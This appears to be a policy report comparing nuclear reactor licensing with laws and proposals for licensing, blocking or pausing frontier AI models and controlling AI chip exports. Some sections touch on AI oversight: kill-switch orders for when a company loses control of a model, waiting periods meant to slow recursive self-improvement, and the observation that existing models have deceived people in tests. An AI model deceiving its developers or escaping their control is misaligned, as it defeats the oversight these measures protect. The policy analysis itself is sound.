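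The commissioners had alternatives. Borchardt (2012), the NRC's senior manager, proposed in *Approach for Addressing Policy Issues Resulting from Court Decision* adding a waste analysis to each urgent application while the staff prepared a new general rule. Borchardt estimated that this would delay the affected applications by a few months to two years. On 7 August the commissioners voted 5–0 for a broader stop. The NRC announced that it would issue no licence that depended on the old rule until it had dealt with the court's decision.

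Power Magazine listed 19 proposed reactors, 12 existing ones whose owners wanted to renew their licences, and the unfinished Watts Bar 2. The NRC staff later listed 23 applications, not reactors, including some it expected to receive before September 2014. Reviews and hearings continued because the commissioners withheld only the final decisions, none of which was imminent.

Hopf (2012), a nuclear engineer who supports the industry, expected the licensing halt to have almost no practical effect in *Update on Nuclear Waste Confidence Court Ruling*. He noted that the Vogtle and Summer projects in Georgia and South Carolina already had their licences, and thought cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity made it unlikely that anyone else would start building within two years. The groups that had asked for the halt also thought that high costs had stalled most of the projects. The episode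 shows that the NRC could suspend licensing nationwide within two months of a court ruling, but it is weak evidence of how such a halt would fare against companies desperate to proceed.

The halt kept new plants from getting licences, while old ones could keep running. World Nuclear News' *NRC suspends final licensing decisions* explained that a plant could run past the end of its licence if its owner had applied for renewal in time. Indian Point 2, near New York City, reached the end of its forty-year licence in September 2013. The NRC could not renew the licence during the halt, but the reactor kept running under this rule, although New York's governor wanted it closed.

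On 26 August 2014 the NRC approved a replacement rule and announced the end of the suspension. The rule was based on a study that considered what would happen if the country never built a permanent store for nuclear waste. The NRC also rejected nearly all of the 22 objections about waste pending in individual cases, because the new rule had settled the issue for every plant. The United States still had nowhere to put the waste permanently, but the study was enough to end the suspension because the court had required the agency to study the problem.

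In 2013, while these decisions were on hold, the NRC refused a licence for a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs because the French company EDF owned the applicant, and the Atomic Energy Act forbids licences for companies under foreign control. Utility Dive reported that the agency had never before upheld the denial of a commercial reactor licence. Until then, American regulators had kept reactors from operating by delaying decisions and attaching conditions.

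### Closing reactors that are already running

Two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered five licensed reactors to shut down. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and two at Surry in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a faulty computer program to check whether the reactors' pipes could survive an earthquake.

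An earthquake shakes a plant both sideways and up and down. Suppose the program calculated that the sideways motion would push a pipe with a force of 10 units in one direction, and the vertical motion with 8 units in the opposite direction. It would have subtracted 8 from 10 and reported a load of 2, even though the two forces may not peak at the same moment or cancel out. A cautious engineer would add them to get 18. Newer programs took the square root of the sum of their squares, about 12.8. A pipe that could withstand a load of 5 would have passed the faulty check and might have broken in an earthquake.

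According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), the error was discovered by accident. Drawings had given the wrong weight for some valves at Beaver Valley. When engineers corrected the weight and modified a safety system, they recalculated the stresses and found some higher than expected. The plant's owner told the NRC in October 1978, but its staff did not learn of the fault in the program until 8 March 1979. The NRC later wrote that it was troubled by how long the discovery had taken.

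The agency then acted within five days. On 13 March it ordered the reactors to be in cold shutdown, with the cooling water below boiling point, within 48 hours. Denton (1979), the official in charge of reactor regulation, told Surry's owner that it had twenty days to answer and could request a hearing. Meanwhile, the reactors had to stay in cold shutdown until the owner had repeated the calculations and made any necessary repairs. In *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, Kenneke reported that the repeat calculations went much more slowly than planned.

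These orders were much more disruptive than a halt on new licences. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report in the Fort Myers News-Press, put the lost capacity at about 4,107 megawatts, predicted higher electricity bills, and said the NRC could not consider the economic consequences of its safety orders. The orders closed at most three of the five reactors while they were still running, though, because Surry 2 was already shut for repairs and Beaver Valley's owner had stopped that reactor on 9 March.

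They also relied on much stronger evidence than the NRC would have needed to refuse a licence. The NRC had a known error, calculations showing overstressed pipes at one plant, and a list of the other plants where the firm had used the same program. After Three Mile Island, it had general doubts about its standards, which were enough to stop new licences, but most of the country's roughly seventy licensed reactors stayed open.

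The threat of an order can be enough to close a reactor. In 1991 the owner of Yankee Rowe, an old reactor in Massachusetts, heard that NRC staff would recommend closing it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*, the owner shut it down on 1 October, and it never restarted.

### Courts, petitioners and states

People outside the agency did much to bring about the halts of 1971 and 2012. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect can request a hearing and later challenge the decision in court. If the court finds that the agency skipped a required step, the agency may be unable to issue licences until it completes that step, even if the court has not decided that reactors are dangerous. Opponents can therefore start a halt fairly easily, but they have little control over how it ends.

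States can also block new reactors. In 1976 California barred its energy commission from approving any new nuclear plant until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities argued that Congress had left the regulation of nuclear power to federal officials.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the California law without dissent. It held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, while states may still decide whether they need more power plants, of what type and at what cost. California said its reason was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close or face unpredictable costs. The Court accepted that explanation and declined to look for a hidden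 motive, but said that a state moratorium based on safety would have been invalid. Two justices disagreed on that point and would have let states refuse nuclear power for safety reasons too.

The federal government has never opened a permanent store for this waste, so California's condition remains unmet and its moratorium has lasted for decades, far longer than any of the federal halts. But the moratorium applies only to plants inside California. Southern California Edison, one of the state's largest utilities, owns part of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona and can import power from it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *As Nuclear Waste Problem Persists, Federal Regulators Freeze Licensing for Reactors* reports that several states had adopted similar moratoria by 2012. Some have since repealed them, including Wisconsin in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022.

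### When the regulator wants reactors

The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had passed every stage of licensing and had held an operating licence for just over a year when the accident happened. A licence reflects the regulator's judgement at the time, which may be wrong. Licensing can therefore stop an activity while officials have doubts, but it helps little when they are mistakenly confident.

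Officials may also have reasons to ignore their doubts. In the early 1970s, tests of emergency cooling systems gave worrying results. The AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress, because it feared they would slow the industry's growth. When the results came out in 1971, critics called for a halt to licensing and the closure of all 11 plants then operating. The AEC had the legal power to stop licensing over the cooling problem but did not want to, and instead set temporary standards that would force some plants to run at lower power.

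A president can push a regulator in the same direction. In November 1973, during an oil crisis, President Nixon asked the AEC to speed up licensing so that a plant would take about six years to complete instead of ten. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also required the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months. When federal funding lapsed that October, a notice on the NRC's *Violations* page listed work under the order among the activities that would continue.

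The order left the ban on unlicensed reactors in place. The NRC can still refuse an application, and an applicant does not automatically get a licence if the NRC misses a deadline. But American regulators have usually held reactors back through long reviews, and the deadlines make that harder. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, which probably made the other commissioners more cautious about resisting. A companion order told the Department of Energy to let companies test new reactor designs under its own authority, without an NRC licence.

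### Why a reactor is hard to hide

The NRC's legal powers work well partly because of the physical nature of reactors. The United States has fewer than a hundred operating power reactors, at about 55 sites. In 1973 a plant took about seven and a half years to build, so officials had years to notice one being built. A finished plant cannot move, and its owner can earn money from it only by supplying electricity to a grid that other people monitor.

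Fuel gives the regulator a second way to detect and stop a breach. A few specialised factories make it under licence, and operators have to account for it. A typical reactor needs new fuel every 18 to 24 months, so even an operator that defied an order would eventually run out. Licensing AI models would require a similar control, and the closest counterpart to fuel is the advanced chip, although a chip is not used up after two years.

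### Reactor licensing under the six tests

| Test | Refusing to license new reactors | Ordering running reactors to shut |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The NRC, under pressure from courts, Congress and the president; states can block plants on economic grounds | The NRC |
| What it withholds | Permission to build, fuel and run a reactor | Permission to keep running |
| Whom it reaches | Anyone in the United States who needs an NRC licence, whoever pays for the reactor | Owners of the reactors named in the order |
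| What happens if nobody acts | A new reactor stays off | The reactor keeps running, even past the end of its licence if the owner applied for renewal in time |
| How breaches come to light | Visible construction, inspections and fuel records | Resident inspectors and the plant's output to the grid |
| What a breach costs | Daily fines, an injunction, and up to ten years in prison | Daily fines, an injunction, loss of the licence and fuel, and possible prosecution |

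Fines alone might not deter a large utility. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour, far more than the maximum daily fine for a single violation. But a utility can't earn money from a plant without fuel, and an executive who might accept the fine as a business expense is less likely to risk prison.

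## Licences and blocking powers for AI models

Developers of frontier AI do not need anything like a reactor licence. The European Union, California and China all have laws on powerful models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but none requires a company to get permission before starting a training run. China comes closest, because a company there has to wait for officials before it offers a model to the public. Elsewhere, a developer can train and release a model unless the authorities intervene.

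### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies book computing time well in advance, so the Commission may receive the notice before training ends. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval at that point to continue the run.

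The Commission has more power once the model is on the European market. It can demand documents from the developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model, which may include seeing its source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. If the evaluation gives the Commission serious reason to fear a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it.

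The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its demands up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are active stops, and they protect only the European market. The Act does not cover research and development on a model before release. Its preamble also leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore withdraw a model from Europe, keep using it in its own laboratory and train the next one in Indiana.

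### California and New York

American states have been reluctant to restrict AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they started training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026.

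California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

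Developers must also follow the framework they publish, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. If a company writes that it will stop training at a certain danger level, California can fine it for continuing. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

New York softened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines will be up to $1 million for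 a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### China's filing rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A filing is formally less than a licence, but in practice officials examine the material and the company waits for a filing number before it launches, so officials can keep the service offline by not issuing a number.

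Under technical guidance from 2024, the regulator also required each company to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, put them to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The bank covered 31 risks, mainly political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. A clear pass mark lets officials process many models, but a model with a perfect score could still be able to escape its developer's control.

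The measures exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

| Law | Before training | Before or at release | After release or harm | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice, if the developer already knows it will cross the threshold | Tests and steps to reduce risk | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer can go ahead |
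| California's SB 53 | A published framework, which the developer writes | A public report on the model | Incident reports and fines | The developer can go ahead |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Faster incident reports and fines | The developer can go ahead |
| China's interim measures | Nothing to file | A security assessment and a filing, for public services | Officials can order changes or suspend the service | The public launch waits; training and internal use continue |

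### Audits and emergency orders

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to audits. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would also give a firm legal basis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI systems.

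The most disputed part of the bipartisan AI draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would probably also prevent a state from imposing its own moratorium on training, like the state law that has kept new reactors out of California for decades.

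LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal design so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that begin above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold officials could change by rule, and increase with the size of the developer. The largest developers would have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, but the bill would not create a licence for the models themselves.

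The bill would give the government much more information than power. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that it would create a public register of large developers and cut the time for reporting an incident from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident would be reportable even if no one had been harmed. But the government could order a halt only in an emergency. A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes suspension or restriction orders that the Secretary of Commerce could issue in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". An official who could not tell whether the next model was safe would probably have no grounds for such an order.

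A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also addresses emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies would need a way to shut down their most powerful models, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it, for example if the company lost control of a model. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

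The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $90 million for a single violation lasting 90 days. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, a company that defied a shutdown order could owe $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over the same period. That is only about 5% of what Amazon spent on the New Carlisle data centre.

### A power to block releases

Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block the release of an AI model it judged unsafe, even without an emergency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft, which is by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes.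 The draft would also override state AI laws.

This would still be an active stop, because officials would need to learn about a model in time, test it and be ready to defend their decision before a judge. Much would therefore depend on who ran the tests, which the negotiators had not settled. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft concerned release, so a company might be able to keep using a blocked model internally.

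A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025 would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. As introduced, the bill would not require a good result for release.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and the reactor procedure

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a system much closer to reactor licensing. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would regulate other advanced models. Developers would have to submit a plan to the department before developing a model and get its approval before deploying the model publicly. Development of advanced AI would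 pause until the department existed and had written safety rules.

The plan resembles a reactor's construction permit, and the approval resembles its operating licence. But a utility cannot start building until the regulator has held a hearing and granted the permit. If an AI developer only has to submit its plan, it could start training without any response from the department.

The later step, the operating licence, fits even less well. A half-built reactor is harmless because it has no fuel, and the owner needs the operating licence to load it. A model gains its abilities during training, and its developer can use it for research long before asking to release it. The closest counterpart of an operating licence would be permission to use a new model inside the company. Regulators could grant this in stages, as the NRC did in 1980 when it let three reactors run at low power before allowing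 full operation.

Regulators would also have less time to review an AI model than a nuclear plant. American regulators had years to examine a plant while workers built it, but a training run rarely makes economic sense beyond about nine months. A department that took two years to review each plan would be judging designs that developers no longer wanted to build.

The initial pause is the clearest example of a default stop in these proposals. It would last until the department finished its rules, so delay would prolong it, as a missed deadline prolonged the 2025 halt in funding for risky pathogen research.

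### A waiting period in law

Anthropic's proposals became stronger during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against heavy-handed regulation. Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further by making testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he extended the proposed power to training and internal use. He set the condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process" (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

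Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes the rest of the plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would assess the risks every time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they released one. The law would also set capability thresholds, and a company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold only if its safety and security had improved to match.

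The newest element is a compulsory waiting period. For a set time after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, several times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The wait is meant to weaken the feedback that drives recursive self-improvement. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

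The compulsory wait, like Anthropic's own, would begin and end by default, regardless of what anyone had learned about the model. The company could also keep using the previous model for research. By Häggström's calculation for six generations of models, the longer waits would delay a loss of control by 360 to 540 days instead of 84.

Lawmakers would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could improve its models in many small steps and never trigger the wait. They would also have to define when training ends, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main run. Enforcing the wait would require access to records of which models researchers had used, which is one reason Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators inside every frontier company.

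### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Strongest power over models | If officials do nothing | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Compulsory audits | Training and release continue | Discussion draft in June; its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict | Training and release continue | Introduced 23 July and sent to two House committees |
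| Lieu–Moran bill | Emergency shutdown orders | Training and release continue | Introduced 23 July |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Blocking a release, subject to court challenge | Training and release continue | No public text by mid-September; talks at a standstill by the end of the month |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A pause, then approval before deployment | Advanced development stays paused until rules exist, and later models stay unreleased | Unveiled 23 September |
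| Amodei's outline | Blocking training, internal use or release; a compulsory wait | One use of a new model waits 60 to 90 days; the rest continues | Published in an essay on 30 November |

All of these proposals have little time left. Cruz said in September that any committee vote on the Senate draft would have to wait until after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that this frustrated him. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

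The next Congress should be more receptive, because Democrats will control both houses. Their Senate leader's office has said AI will be a top priority. But a bill also needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing how inaction had hurt them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto could steer Congress towards light rules.

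Reporting, audits and testing have the best chance of becoming law, because members of both parties have already sponsored them. A power to block releases is possible, because two senior Republicans helped negotiate one. A pause that lasts until a new department writes its rules looks very unlikely before 2029, when the next president takes office.

Anthropic's support may not help much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his ideas outside the company.

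### What a licensing office would still lack

Even with a law behind it, an AI licensing office would lack criteria for deciding which models are safe, whereas the NRC had criteria for reactors when it opened. Reactor engineers can calculate the load on a pipe in an earthquake and compare it with what the pipe can bear, but nobody can do the equivalent for a model's tendency to deceive its developers.

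An office can withhold licences without criteria for granting them, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island, but a moratorium needs criteria to end. If officials cannot say what would satisfy them, they will face growing pressure either to keep refusing every applicant or to approve models because their paperwork is good.

Inspectors are also scarce. The people best able to examine frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, or for a few small organisations such as METR. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors, but the developers would choose and hire them, which would give auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The bill's sponsors seem aware of this, since they would have Congress's own auditors report every year on whether the private auditors remained independent.

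The hardest problem may be defining what needs a licence. A reactor is easy to recognise, but a compute threshold can miss dangerous models as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a developer could match a model that took 5×10²⁶ FLOP about nineteen months later while staying under a licensing threshold of 10²⁶. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but then they would have to license more and more companies.

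Definitions based on revenue or release have gaps too. The company Safe Superintelligence set out to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it could escape California's heavier duties for lack of revenue, although *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts its value at $32 billion.

Sanders and Casar's bill would instead ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. A test based on capabilities would still work if training became more efficient. But developers usually discover what a model can do only after training it. Existing models have also deceived people in tests, so the definition, read literally, might cover products that millions of people use.

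### Who would gain from a licence

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) raises the question of who would benefit most from rules proposed by the head of a leading AI company. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They have a related fear that licensing will entrench the companies already at the top, even if officials are honest.

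The Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about its cooling tests supports the fear of regulatory capture. An AI office that hired from AI companies, relied on their tests and expected its staff to return to them would be open to the same influence. Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1975, and doing the same for AI would help. Letting outsiders challenge a licence in court would also help, although they could then use lawsuits to prolong a halt.

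Capture could also take the form of a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill preempts state safeguards and lacks a route for whistleblowers. Amodei's position on preemption is hard to explain as self-interest. Lotz reports that he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

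Supporters answer the fear of entrenchment by pointing out that the bills would cover few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it would focus on only a handful (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A start-up would need an auditor only if it could afford 10²⁶ FLOP, and the auditor's fee would be small compared with the cost of that much computing.

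This reply works well for audits but poorly for a moratorium. Old reactors kept running during the licensing halts. Similarly, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models during a halt on training, while a challenger could not train a competing model. Limiting what the leaders could do with their best models during the halt would reduce this advantage, but it would also take products away from customers who rely on them.

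A president could also misuse the power to block models. If officials had been able to withhold a licence during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they could have threatened the company's next model as well as its contracts. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make such a threat harder to carry out. Anthropic has continued to argue for a blocking power since the dispute, which suggests it considers the risk acceptable.

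### Prior restraint

Developers might argue that requiring a licence violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for exports of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule, so the question was not settled.

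In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a Maryland law that required cinemas to get a film approved before showing it. The Court ruled that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and must go to court and bear the burden of proof to keep a film off the screen. If courts applied the same rules to AI models, a licensing office could not impose a moratorium on training by leaving applications unanswered. It would have to go to court and prove its case against each model it wanted to block.

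The government would reply that a training licence regulates a computation, not a message. Judges allow rules that incidentally restrict speech if the rules serve an important purpose unrelated to the speech and restrict no more of it than necessary. A limit on training, imposed because the resulting model might help someone make a virus, would have a reasonable chance of passing that test. A ban on publishing a model's weights would be harder to defend, since publication looks more like speech. A rule about which opinions a chatbot may express would probably fail.

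### Losing ground to China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its "edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to.

The objection is stronger the longer a halt lasts. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-to-90-day limit on one use of a new model would use up at most part of that lead. The halts in reactor licensing each lasted a year or two, and a halt that long could erase the lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed.

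Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, denying Chinese companies remote use of American data centres, and preventing the theft or copying of American models. Sanders and Casar would have the new department seek an international ban on superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. Both proposals rely on measures outside the licence because an American licensing office has no authority over Chinese laboratories.

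### Licences and blocking powers under the six tests

| Test | Laws in force in the EU and California | A US power to block models | A full US licence for training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The European Commission; California's attorney general | Commerce, Homeland Security or another agency, with review by courts | A new department or commission |
| What it withholds | Access to the European market; nothing in California | Permission to release and, in Amodei's version, to train or use internally | Permission to train, use or release |
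| Whom it reaches | Companies selling in Europe; large developers covered by California's law | Developers of the most advanced models in the United States | Anyone in the United States above the threshold, whoever pays |
| What happens if nobody acts | Training and release continue | Training and release continue | The model stays untrained or unused |
| How breaches come to light | Companies' own reports, Commission evaluations and whistleblowers | Government tests, auditors and incident reports | Inspectors, auditors and records of computing use |
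| What a breach costs | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU; up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to $20 million a day in the Lieu–Moran bill | Whatever Congress decides; for reactors, daily fines and up to ten years in prison |

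## Control of AI chips

Requiring a licence to train an AI model would take a new law from Congress, but the US government already licenses the export of the chips used for training. These controls date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has revised them several times since. The bureau aims to keep American developers ahead of foreign ones, but several researchers have proposed basing a moratorium on the same controls.

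### Why chips look controllable

AI chips are easier to track than training methods, which researchers can carry in their heads, or model weights, which can be sent over the internet. Chips must be physically shipped, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments with influence over those three companies could, in principle, learn where nearly every new chip went.

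The number of chips a training run needs is its total FLOP divided by the operations one chip can complete in the time available. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it does useful work 40% of the time, it completes about 3.1×10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion.

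Training runs have since grown larger and chips faster. The largest known run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, can perform about 5×10¹⁵ operations a second in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are five times those in the earlier calculation, so the run would still need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, it would need about 64,000.

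Better training methods change the answer much more. If developers could reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, they would need only 3,200 Blackwell chips for 90 days, or all 32,000 for nine days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take a little over two years.

A tenfold gain would make the Blackwell cluster harder to detect by shrinking it from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s to 8,000. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000. An agency would therefore have little trouble finding the larger cluster but might miss the smaller one.

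### What American export control covers

The bureau's list of controlled goods covers advanced chips under code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The limits are based mainly on a performance score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The H100 scores 15,824. Anyone who wants to send a listed chip to a restricted destination or customer must apply for a licence, and as with a reactor licence, the activity is prohibited by default until the regulator approves it.

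The controls still apply after chips leave the United States, both when they are re-exported from one foreign country to another and when they are transferred to a new user within a foreign country. They also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can control a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

US export rules for AI chips depend on the customer's nationality as well as its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that supplying these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China requires a license, even if the chips are for a site in another country. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The agency introduced this requirement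 in 2023, but exporters had reason to wonder whether it still applied, because officials had stopped enforcing a broader set of rules.

Those broader rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last week. It would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and repealed it in November 2026.

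Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The bureau can also bar a company from exporting and impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of 32,000 H100s could therefore bring a civil penalty of about $2 billion, far more than the maximum fines in the current AI bills.

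### The rules of 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments of each product to China cannot exceed half of those to American users. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before the chips are exported.

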